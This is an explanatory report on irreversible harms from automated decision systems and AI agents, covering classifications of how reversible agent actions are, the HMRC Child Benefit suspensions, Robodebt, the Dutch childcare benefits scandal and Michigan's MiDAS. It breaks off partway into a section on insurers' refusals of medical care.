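# Harms from AI agents that act irreversibly in finance, medicine and public administration

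## What automated agents decide, and when a decision cannot be undone

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or largely determine decisions about people, such as whether a benefit continues, whether an insurer pays for an operation or whether a bank account stays open. Public offices, insurers and banks have used simple versions for decades. AI agents are newer systems, built on a language model, that pursue a task over several steps using tools that change things outside the system. An agent can send a payment, cancel a booking or close a customer's file, and each such action through another program is a tool call. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system on its customers, patients or citizens, and it is often separate from the developer that built the system.

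When these systems go wrong, the harm usually takes one of three forms. A wrongful denial refuses or stops something the person was entitled to under the applicable rules, as when an insurer's software turns down a scan that the patient's policy covers. A lockout is the loss of access to an account, and often to the channel for contesting that loss. For example, a bank might freeze a customer's account after a fraud alert, leaving the customer unable to log in to the app through which the bank takes complaints. A commitment is a promise, contract or payment that binds, or arguably binds, the party the system acts for. For example, the assistant on a tax office's website might tell someone that a late return carries no penalty, and that person then files late. Commitments differ from the other two in who holds what is at stake. A bank that has frozen an account still has the money and can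 release it, but after an agent pays a stranger, the money is in the stranger's possession.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of automated agent applies fixed rules. For example, Child Benefit, a British payment to families, stops automatically for a child of 16 to 19 if the parent does not confirm that the child will stay in education. Two families with the same facts on file get the same result, so a mistake has to come from the rule or the file.

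Data matching links records about the same person in two databases and flags discrepancies. Its weak point is inferring a fact about the person's life from a discrepancy.

A developer fits a statistical model to past cases, and the model gives each new case a predictive score, such as the estimated chance that a card payment is fraudulent. The deployer picks the threshold score that triggers an action. Any usable threshold will catch some legitimate cases, called false positives, and their proportion depends on precision and base rates.

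Unlike all of these, a language-model agent does not follow a path written in advance. It chooses each tool call based on what the last one returned. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of where such agents were used around the start of that year. Software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers of the company, which develops the Claude models. Finance, customer service and a handful of other business uses each made up a few per cent at most. The sample covers one provider, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its models ordered were executed. Still, it is consistent with the wider record, in which most documented large-scale harm comes from rules, matching and scores, while the evidence on language-model agents consists mainly of incidents and tests.

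Some regulators do not distinguish between kinds of automated system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from rules-based systems to neural networks. The word "assists" is important, as the following case shows.

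### One stopped payment, from the airline to the letter

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the United Kingdom. In August 2025 it began a large search for claimants who had moved abroad without reporting it, and by the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 people. The system matched data and did not use a language model. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the decision chain (the sequence of data, rules, outputs and human approvals that ends in an action) in enough detail to follow a single payment through it.

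The process starts with airlines, which send passengers' details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before departure. The data therefore show who intended to fly, including people who then missed their flight. Britain does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving, and this first rollout used only flights, so a parent who flew out and returned by ferry appeared never to have come home. The parents in GB News' *HMRC warning* include one who missed a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and Tina Pearson, a childminder from East Yorkshire who had no passport and had not booked a flight.

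The Home Office then compared HMRC's claimants with the travel data and returned those who seemed to have been away for twelve weeks or more. The search looked back five years, instead of twelve months as in the previous year's pilot, a change that nobody at HMRC had planned. The share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun.

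HMRC then removed some cases before contacting anyone, such as claimants who had died or who worked abroad for the Crown. In the pilot, experienced compliance officers had also checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs of a continuing British job, and had dropped 527 of 4,183 matches on that ground. This was the main point at which a person compared the travel flag with independent evidence before any payments stopped. The experienced officers were not available in time for the rollout. HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them and moved it to the end of the process. The people running the exercise made this decision among themselves at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise.

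HMRC then suspended the payment and sent the letter at the same time. It told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making, since its staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance. That may be accurate, but staff opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October alone, and with the payroll check gone, an officer had little besides the travel flag to go on. It is hard to see on what basis the officer would have overruled the flag, so the match largely determined the outcome even though staff made the suspensions.

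From this point, correcting a mistake depended on the claimant, who had a month to reply. Those who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Officers read the replies and either reinstated or ended each award. HMRC also ended the award of anyone who did not reply. A claimant could then ask for an internal review, called a Mandatory Reconsideration, and after that could appeal.

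So people were involved at several stages, but when the payments stopped they lacked information that could have changed their minds. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the front and reversed the order of the last steps. HMRC now sends the letter first and suspends the payment only if a month passes without a reply.

There is a case for suspending payments first. HMRC may never recover money paid to someone who has left the country, so waiting can also cause an irreversible loss, and 61% of the enquiries in the pilot ended in a finding of ineligibility. But a month's wait risks only about £117 per wrongly paid claim, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week for a first child. A family that is entitled to that money and counting on it could miss a bill without it.

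### What it means to undo an action

An action is irreversible if nobody able to act can fully undo its effects, even if money can later make up for them. This definition separates restoration, which brings back the earlier state exactly, from compensation, which makes up for a loss that remains. Two papers from 2026 use this distinction to classify the actions of language-model agents. Both are more exact than ordinary usage, although neither was written with benefit offices in mind.

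In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) start from a user who changes their mind while an agent is halfway through a task. Software can always restore the agent's working memory to an earlier point. The problem is what the agent has already done to the world, which they divide into four classes.

An *idempotent* action, such as reading a file, changes nothing. A *reversible* action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ comes to the same as doing nothing; creating a file and deleting it is their example. A *compensable* action has no inverse, but some follow-up leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions, as when the agent cancels a ticket for a fee. For an *irreversible* action no compensation exists, or it costs too much to be worth attempting. (The word "idempotent" is a little unlucky. Strictly, it means that doing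 a thing twice has the same effect as doing it once, and that is also true of setting a payment's status to "suspended". The paper's own gloss makes clear that the class is for actions that leave the world alone.)

Zhai and colleagues then prove that if an agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new instructions, some cost is unavoidable, and that if the step was irreversible, no plan can satisfy the instructions in full. Each result follows directly from the definitions, so the proof takes one line per class. Since even a more capable model cannot unsend an email, the results show that the remedy lies with the deployer, who can add a cancellation route to a tool or put the irreversible step last.

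Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels, R0 to R4. The two schemes line up roughly as follows.

| What recovery takes | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the world has not changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Exact return to the earlier state | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| A known further step, at a cost, to an acceptable state | Compensable | R2, compensable; the cost must have a limit and be knowable |
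| A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things |
| No recovery exists | Irreversible | R4, irreversible; includes any disclosure |

Under the suggested policy for each level, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It should ask before an R2 action unless it has a pre-approved budget, ask before every R3 action, and never take an R4 action on its own. R3 is the most relevant level for lockouts because Waghmare and Sufi assign it the whole category of changes to access and availability. Cutting off someone's access therefore counts as R3 even if an administrator could easily restore it.

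The most useful part of the paper may be its test for R1. Exact restoration requires that

- the prior state is on record in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action;
- the actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's intervention;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted upon the changed state.

An audit log can satisfy the first requirement and leave the other two unmet. When HMRC suspended payments, it met the first two, because it had each award on record and full power to reinstate it. But once a payday had passed, the family had already acted on the change, for example by borrowing or leaving a bill unpaid. From then on, only compensation was possible.

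Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later changes, as Waghmare and Sufi show in small experiments on files and databases. When they restored a whole file to its condition before the agent's edit, they erased the changes that someone else had made since. This happened in all eight trials with a later edit. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added, and afterwards the database looked exactly as it had at the start. A benefit office that restored a claimant's file to the day before a mistaken suspension would likewise lose a change of address the claimant had reported after that day.

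The labels are not very firm so far. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 with AI assistance. The approved ratings matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases and were higher in 67, partly because it is unclear how much weight to give the chance that an outsider notices a change. The two papers also disagree about sending an email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because one can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi rate content that an agent deliberately delivers to outsiders as R4.

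Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of tool calls and reports that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft list, 21% of the tools are R4. These figures do not conflict, because the first is a share of calls and the second is a share of tools, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. Even a small share of irreversible calls is a concern if those calls move money.

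*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety filter for agents, adds two refinements. The first covers actions that can be undone only while some condition holds, such as a booking that the customer may cancel free of charge until midnight. The second gives each step in a sequence a recoverability score between 0 and 1 and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step reduces the sequence's score to 0. That seems the right way to think about decision chains too. At HMRC, every step before the suspension was easy to reverse, but this did not help the people whose payments stopped.

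### When the record recovers and the person does not

Both classifications take the point of view of the party the agent acts for. In Zhai and colleagues' scheme, a compensated state has to be acceptable under the user's instructions, and in Waghmare and Sufi's, the party whose authority the agent uses has to accept what remains. This makes sense for an agent that tidies its owner's files, because the owner is also the person affected. In finance, medicine and public administration, the agent usually acts for a deployer, and the person affected is someone else, such as a claimant or patient.

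An action is technically irreversible if nobody can return the record, account or system to its earlier state. It is practically irreversible if the person affected cannot get back to where they would have been, even if the record is corrected. An office can reinstate a benefit in seconds, but by then the tenant may have missed the rent and the landlord may have begun an eviction. A patient may die before the family wins an appeal and the insurer changes its file to show the treatment as approved.

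Technically, HMRC's exercise was almost fully reversible. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that by late July HMRC had found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible and about 9,300 ineligible, and that it had reinstated the eligible claimants' awards and backdated the payments. Backdating could not undo the weeks claimants had spent without the money, for which HMRC offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, or about £63 each.

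HMRC cited that low figure as a sign that claimants had not fared badly. That may be right, but the figure could equally mean that few people knew they could ask, or that parents who had spent an autumn gathering bank statements did not want to gather more. HMRC could not calculate how long eligible families had waited, on average, to get their money back, so the practical harm is largely unmeasured.

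Canada's directive, as worded before a June 2025 amendment (recorded in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*), sorted decisions into four levels by their likely impact on the people affected. Level I decisions often lead to impacts that are "reversible and brief", and Level IV decisions to impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual". A human had to make the final decision at the upper levels.

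The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still includes questions about how reversible and how lasting a decision is, but it adds those scores to all the others. Questions about impact contribute at most 52 of 169 points. A system with the worst possible score on all of them and zero on the rest would reach 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact", though no real system would score zero on the rest. Because the scores are added, good marks for data handling can offset a decision that nobody can undo. Kang and colleagues' weakest-step rule would not allow this.

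### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent pays £400 to the wrong firm and the firm refunds it three days later. The refund restores the balance, but it is a second payment, not a reversal of the first, and it usually depends on the recipient's cooperation, so the payer can't count on restoring the balance alone. Zhai and colleagues list a settled transaction as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi would allow R2 where a known refund route exists at a limited cost, but warn that a refund alone does not show that the consequences are bounded. In this example, they would not be bounded if the account was empty for those three days and a mortgage payment bounced.

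Read strictly, the definition makes practically every mistaken payment irreversible, even a £5 payment that is returned within the hour. I think the definition is still usable, but an irreversible mistake is not necessarily a serious one.

 Waghmare and Sufi make the same point when they describe reversibility as a separate question from severity.

An agent can usually delete a public message it has posted, but it cannot remove what readers have already learned, so Waghmare and Sufi keep such a message at R4 even after deletion. Zhai and colleagues' treatment of email suggests a milder view, which is right for some messages. A correction repairs nearly all the harm when a council's agent posts the wrong opening hours, but none when it posts a tenant's medical history, and in that case it may also draw in new readers. The two papers differ because they cover different effects of the same act.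 A correction can replace a false belief, but it cannot make people forget a true one. A mistaken promise falls between these cases, since its effect depends on whether anyone relied on it before it was deleted.

The treatment delayed by six weeks is the hardest of the three cases. An insurer's system refuses prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before treatment to be sure that the insurer will pay. The doctor objects, and in the sixth week the insurer approves. The insurer's records show the refusal as fully reversed. A patient whose knee problem is not getting worse has still had six weeks of pain, a real but temporary loss. If the patient has a fast-growing tumour, the delay may have ruled out a treatment that would have worked. Often nobody can know which patients suffered lasting harm, because nobody can observe how the same illness would have gone with prompt care. The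 harm may show up only as a higher risk across many patients.

This case also exposes a gap in the classes for agents, which are based on what a tool call changes. A refusal may change one status field, and an agent that reads a request and leaves it in a queue changes nothing, which both schemes, read literally, place in the safest class. To see the patient's loss, one has to compare the outcome with what the patient was entitled to, and by what date, rather than with the state of the file before the agent opened it. Pausing to ask a human is the sensible default before a payment or a deletion, but it does not prevent this kind of harm unless someone answers quickly.

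## Official inquiries into wrongly stopped benefits and false debts

The public can follow the HMRC exercise in such detail because the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments for Parliament, could read HMRC's internal papers and question its staff. Official bodies have also examined three other large failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and MiDAS, the system Michigan used to police unemployment benefits. HMRC matched data, Robodebt and MiDAS combined matching with fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office used fixed rules alongside a predictive score, so none of the four systems was a language-model agent.

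These inquiries can establish what warnings officials received, the order in which they made decisions and how many people those decisions affected. They are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen, because governments rarely open an inquiry until the harm has become public. That sometimes takes more than a decade, as it did with the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. A matching exercise that goes well, or fails without attracting public attention, usually leaves no public report.

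### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

The match counted a parent as still abroad unless airline data showed a flight home. Data on people entering the country exist, but not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. Parents who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin crossed an open land border, which left no record of their return. Other records were wrong or belonged to a different traveller. Because the search went back five years, HMRC opened enquiries about absences from before the child was born.

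Jessica Paine, a lecturer on the Isle of Wight, received a letter stating that she had left the country in March 2024. She had booked a work trip to Mexico, but the trip never took place. When she rang HMRC, it had no record of the three times she had left and returned to Britain that year, according to *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. The article is part of a series by The Detail, a Belfast news site, that helped to expose the failures.

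The payroll check that HMRC dropped before the rollout would not have helped Paine, who is self-employed. It was a weaker safeguard than one might assume from the later argument over its removal. In the pilot, the travel data wrongly flagged 1,938 families, and experienced officers using payroll records cleared only 527 of them, about 27%. HMRC stopped the payments of the other 1,411.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it stopped payments before asking anyone because it already worked this way in similar small exercises, and because the law on Child Benefit gives it discretion to act when there appears to be a question over eligibility. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an internal document shows that officials also expected a suspension to push claimants into getting in touch and showing that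 they were still entitled. HMRC had some trouble getting answers, since few claimants attended the telephone interviews it offered early in the pilot. But a suspension prompts a reply because the family misses the money, so on this reasoning the loss to eligible families was part of how the process worked.

### What HMRC knew beforehand

The Home Office had told HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where a person lived. HMRC officials still judged the risk of wrongly flagging people "remote" and "tolerable", and the likely harm "minimal", in data protection papers described in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. The officials expected appeals to correct mistakes and decided not to consult parents.

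In a separate equality assessment, HMRC accepted that the exercise would catch some eligible families. It estimated that they would make up under 1% of all recipients and expected them to face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was correct, as about 14,000 eligible families lost payments, or roughly 0.2% of recipients. But it measured the chance that a family receiving the benefit would be sent a letter by mistake, while HMRC's staff needed to know how likely it was that a family sent a letter was eligible. In the pilot, 39% of enquiries had involved eligible families.

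The pilot's warning was even clearer in Northern Ireland, where the travel data flagged 129 families as having left but only 28 had, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. These families were too few to change the national average much, so HMRC would have had to split its results by region to see the problem. In the rollout, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families in Northern Ireland. Marks reported in September 2026 that 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible.

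Nobody outside HMRC could stop the changes made between the pilot and the rollout. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what a department did with the matches afterwards. HMRC did not tell the board about the payroll check and was not required to.

### How many suspensions were wrong

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that a payroll check cleared. Its figures are for April 2026.

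| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

So in the rollout 14,156 families, or 59%, lost payments and then turned out to be eligible. (The National Audit Office gives "over 8000" in its short summary, which appears to leave out the 5,327 whom the later payroll check cleared.)

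Neither the 59% nor the 38% is fully reliable. From late October HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, and it thinks this explains the lower share of ineligible claims. A phone call is weaker evidence than a bank statement, so HMRC may have cleared some parents who had moved abroad. The hurried payroll check was also less thorough than the one in the pilot and worked in the claimant's favour. HMRC also wrongly classed some eligible people as ineligible. Some of those whose awards it ended for not replying may have missed the letter or given up. In the pilot, about 14% of the findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

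Early figures on the scheme were misleading because HMRC cleared three-quarters of the eligible families by mid-November but closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. In Marks's monthly figures, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible at the end of December, which made the scheme look nearly worthless at finding ineligible claims. By the end of February the share had risen to 41%. Marks told Parliament in January that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong, then lowered this to around 60% in March.

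A rate of 38% is also not very unusual. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it finds fraud or error in about half of its other Child Benefit enquiries, and that it found them in around 40% of its enquiries into tax credits, an older benefit. In those exercises, too, half or more of the people questioned had a valid claim. The 2025 exercise probably stood out because so many families lost their payments at once.

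HMRC was poorly placed to notice this. It tracked how many ineligible claims its staff found and how much money they saved, but set no targets for how claimants fared. Complaints, which it counted for all Child Benefit checks together, did not rise, although telephone calls increased from 403 in the week of 22 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. HMRC realised around mid-October that it needed to act. Yet it opened 9,839 enquiries, about two-fifths of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October, and did not stop opening new ones until the end of the month.

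### Why HMRC started again

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with other changes besides asking claimants first and checking payroll records. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data. HMRC excluded families from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It shortened the form, asked for two pieces of evidence instead of four and let claimants upload them. At first it opened 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

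After these changes, HMRC still includes claimants from Northern Ireland who travel to other countries, so a family that flies from Belfast to Italy and returns through Dublin could presumably still receive a letter. The family would now keep its payments if it replied within a month, but advice groups told HMRC that a month was tight because its letters can take weeks to arrive.

HMRC has a reasonable case for carrying on. It estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million a year, or 2% of spending on Child Benefit, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so an overpayment can run for many years. The obvious alternative, asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time, would trouble far more people. The National Audit Office agreed that HMRC should keep trying such methods,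 but with better control of the risks.

However, the expected savings have shrunk. Based on the pilot, HMRC projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. It estimated savings of £60 million from the first rollout, compared with the £128 million expected for the year. Marks now expects the total to fall short of the £350 million announced in 2024.

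By late July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of the closed cases. That share may well rise, as it did in the first rollout. But the original projection assumed that HMRC would find around 75,000 invalid claims, and if only half of its enquiries find one, it would have to question some 150,000 families. Marks has also proposed searching the data for absences over a longer period, which was one of the changes that caused trouble in 2025. This time HMRC intends to screen out absences that ended before the award began.

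### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

HMRC drew a doubtful conclusion from incomplete records. In Australia the records were largely sound, and the government created the discrepancy itself by dividing a number. The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a judgment of the Federal Court, describes how it worked:

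1. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, obtained a person's income for a longer period from the Australian Taxation Office.
2. The system spread that income evenly over the period, which gave an assumed income for every fortnight. This is income averaging.
3. It compared the assumed income with what the person had reported to the department. If the assumed figure was higher, it treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.
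4. The department required the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person did not explain it well enough, the department determined that they owed a debt. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and spends the second half on benefits. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

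| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income reported to the department | None required | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | No comparison | A$1,000 |

Averaging moves half of her earnings into a period when she had none, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$13,000. Under an illustrative rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, she would seem to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight. The department would then claim A$5,850 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so this doesn't reduce the false debt.

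If a person earned *Y* over the year, was on benefit for *k* of its 26 fortnights and earned *E* in those fortnights, averaging produces apparent undeclared income of *kY*/26 − *E*. This is zero only if the person's average fortnightly earnings were the same on benefit as over the whole year. People mostly claim when they have lost work or have little of it, so the error tends to go against them. But if someone did most of their paid work while on benefit and hid it, averaging would understate how much they hid.

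Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight, so even a result of zero would not establish what that person was owed. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that the government could not possibly have done it.

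### Who had to prove what

A debt collector normally has to show that the debt exists. Under Robodebt, the department showed only that two numbers differed, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. The scheme looked at income as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. The department had the power to request these documents itself or compel their production.

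HMRC's process, like the Australian scheme, counted a failure to reply against the person, although people who have moved house, are ill or do not understand the letter are likely not to reply. The Australian scheme was harsher in one respect, because people might have to reconstruct a casual job's fortnightly pay from years ago, whereas British parents had to show where they lived now or had lived recently.

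### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) revealed thousands of internal documents. Its most important finding concerns what officials knew at the start. Beach quotes the relevant passages at length, and they allow a fairly exact chronology.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials at Human Services told ministers in a paper on the proposal that legislation would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the paper on 20 February. By 3 March, the budget version of the proposal left out the legal risk, did not mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was necessary. It also falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed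 income. Cabinet approved it, and the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. Tribunals had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many cases, but the scheme continued until November 2019. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this description in his statement on receiving the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

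These findings show that Robodebt's false debts came from its design rather than a software error. The program did what its designers intended, but they had chosen a calculation that could not establish what the law required, and several of them had reason to know it.

The Commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people affected should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language how a system works, and outside experts should be able to examine its rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rules might well have exposed Robodebt sooner, because anyone who had done seasonal work could have recognised the error in step 2.

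### Repayment and compensation

In total, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. The settlement has a separate category for those whose debt, when the department recalculated it lawfully, was at least as large as the amount it had collected. The figure of 433,000 therefore counts the people against whom the government used an unlawful method, which is more than the number who owed nothing.

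The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million under a first class-action settlement. Documents from the Royal Commission then gave claimants grounds to reopen the case and allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to a further A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, from which a litigation funder receives A$35 million. Up to A$13.5 million is for legal costs and up to A$60 million is for administering the settlement.

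About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 if the government collected money it should not have, or A$1,000 in some other cases if they can show a loss. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence, so people whom the government once told to find old documents may have to do so again. People receive nothing if they answered the first letter with details of their income and the department calculated their debt from those details.

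The lawyers administering the settlement expect to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and start the individual ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore have waited more than a decade. The settlement also covers relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed, a harm that refunding the debt could not undo. Beach referred to many documented cases of deaths connected with these debts and wrote that no sum of money could ever be adequate.

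### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an all-or-nothing rule caused the worst damage. The tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents must cover part of the cost themselves. The tax office interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the entire year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. A gap of a few hundred euros could therefore produce a debt of tens of thousands. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childminding agency under suspicion, before examining each family's case.

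From 2013 the tax office used a model fitted to past cases to help choose which applications to check. The model scored applications for the risk of error, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax office €2.75 million. The score led to checks on some families, but the repayment rule ruined them, and parents selected by a perfectly fair model would still have been exposed to that rule.

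A committee of the Dutch parliament published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of the roughly 69,000 applicants as wronged. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they cover only people who applied and leave out the families whom the tax office treated correctly. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the government has cancelled many of their debts.

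### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' wage records, and in some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of that quarter, the same mistake as Robodebt on a smaller scale. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

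This went further than Robodebt, because fraud depends on intent, which comparing wage records cannot show. The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. Its review of past cases, completed in 2017, overturned 85% of about 40,000 findings that the system had made alone and 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. In total, roughly 44,000 accusations were false. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped.

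Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after its Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle their class action.

### Whom the inquiries named

The Australian Royal Commission was by far the most specific. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, by taking the proposal forward without asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. It also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused his power as minister by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison has rejected the findings.

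In the class action, claimants accused the holders of five senior posts, including the head of Human Services and its chief lawyer, of misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that a particular official knew the scheme was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. Because the case settled, no court will rule on these claims. Beach thought the claim against individuals was hard to establish, though stronger from 2017 on, but that holding the government liable for its officials' actions would have been "smooth sailing".

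The Dutch committee spread the blame more widely, criticising ministers, the tax office, the parliament that had passed such a strict law and the courts that had upheld it. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation of the tax office. Michigan moved the head of its unemployment agency to another post, and most of the later argument was in court, over whether the state had to pay.

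In Britain no inquiry has so far named anyone. HMRC's internal auditors criticised the lack of a senior official in charge and found that staff had taken the key decisions at too low a level. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the staff who dropped the payroll check had felt empowered to make such decisions. It would be unfair to treat them like the Australian officials, since nothing published suggests that they knew they were acting unlawfully or hid a warning. The managers who let an exercise on this scale begin without a senior official in charge probably failed more seriously, but the lack of such an official also makes it hard to identify those managers.

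The inquiries differ partly because the conduct differed and partly because the available evidence did. In Australia, a signed and dated paper set out the legal problem, and a later one left it out. HMRC had no formal assessment of the risk of dropping the payroll check, so no comparable paper existed. It has since put a director-led group in charge of overseeing these checks, including any decision to increase their number. In *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the UK Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, opened its own inquiry into how government should manage the risks of trying out such methods.

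## Court files and released records on refused medical care

Most of the evidence on how American health insurers use software to refuse care comes from a class action, a Senate staff investigation, company data that reached reporters, and some 1,800 pages of records that the federal government released after a digital-rights group sued for them. No inquiry with the powers of Australia's Royal Commission has examined the practice. These sources can show what an insurer promised, what a contractor told the agency that hired it, and how many requests were refused. They seldom show whether a particular refusal was wrong, because an independent doctor would have to read the patient's file to judge that.

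Most of the disputes involve Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans who are 65 or older or have a disability. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care.

### Where software enters the decision

A request for prior authorization usually goes through four steps:

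1. The doctor's office sends the insurer a code for the treatment, the diagnosis and supporting notes.
2. The insurer compares these with its coverage criteria, which might require, for example, that a patient try physiotherapy before a spinal injection.
3. A nurse or doctor working for the insurer reviews any request that does not clearly meet the criteria.
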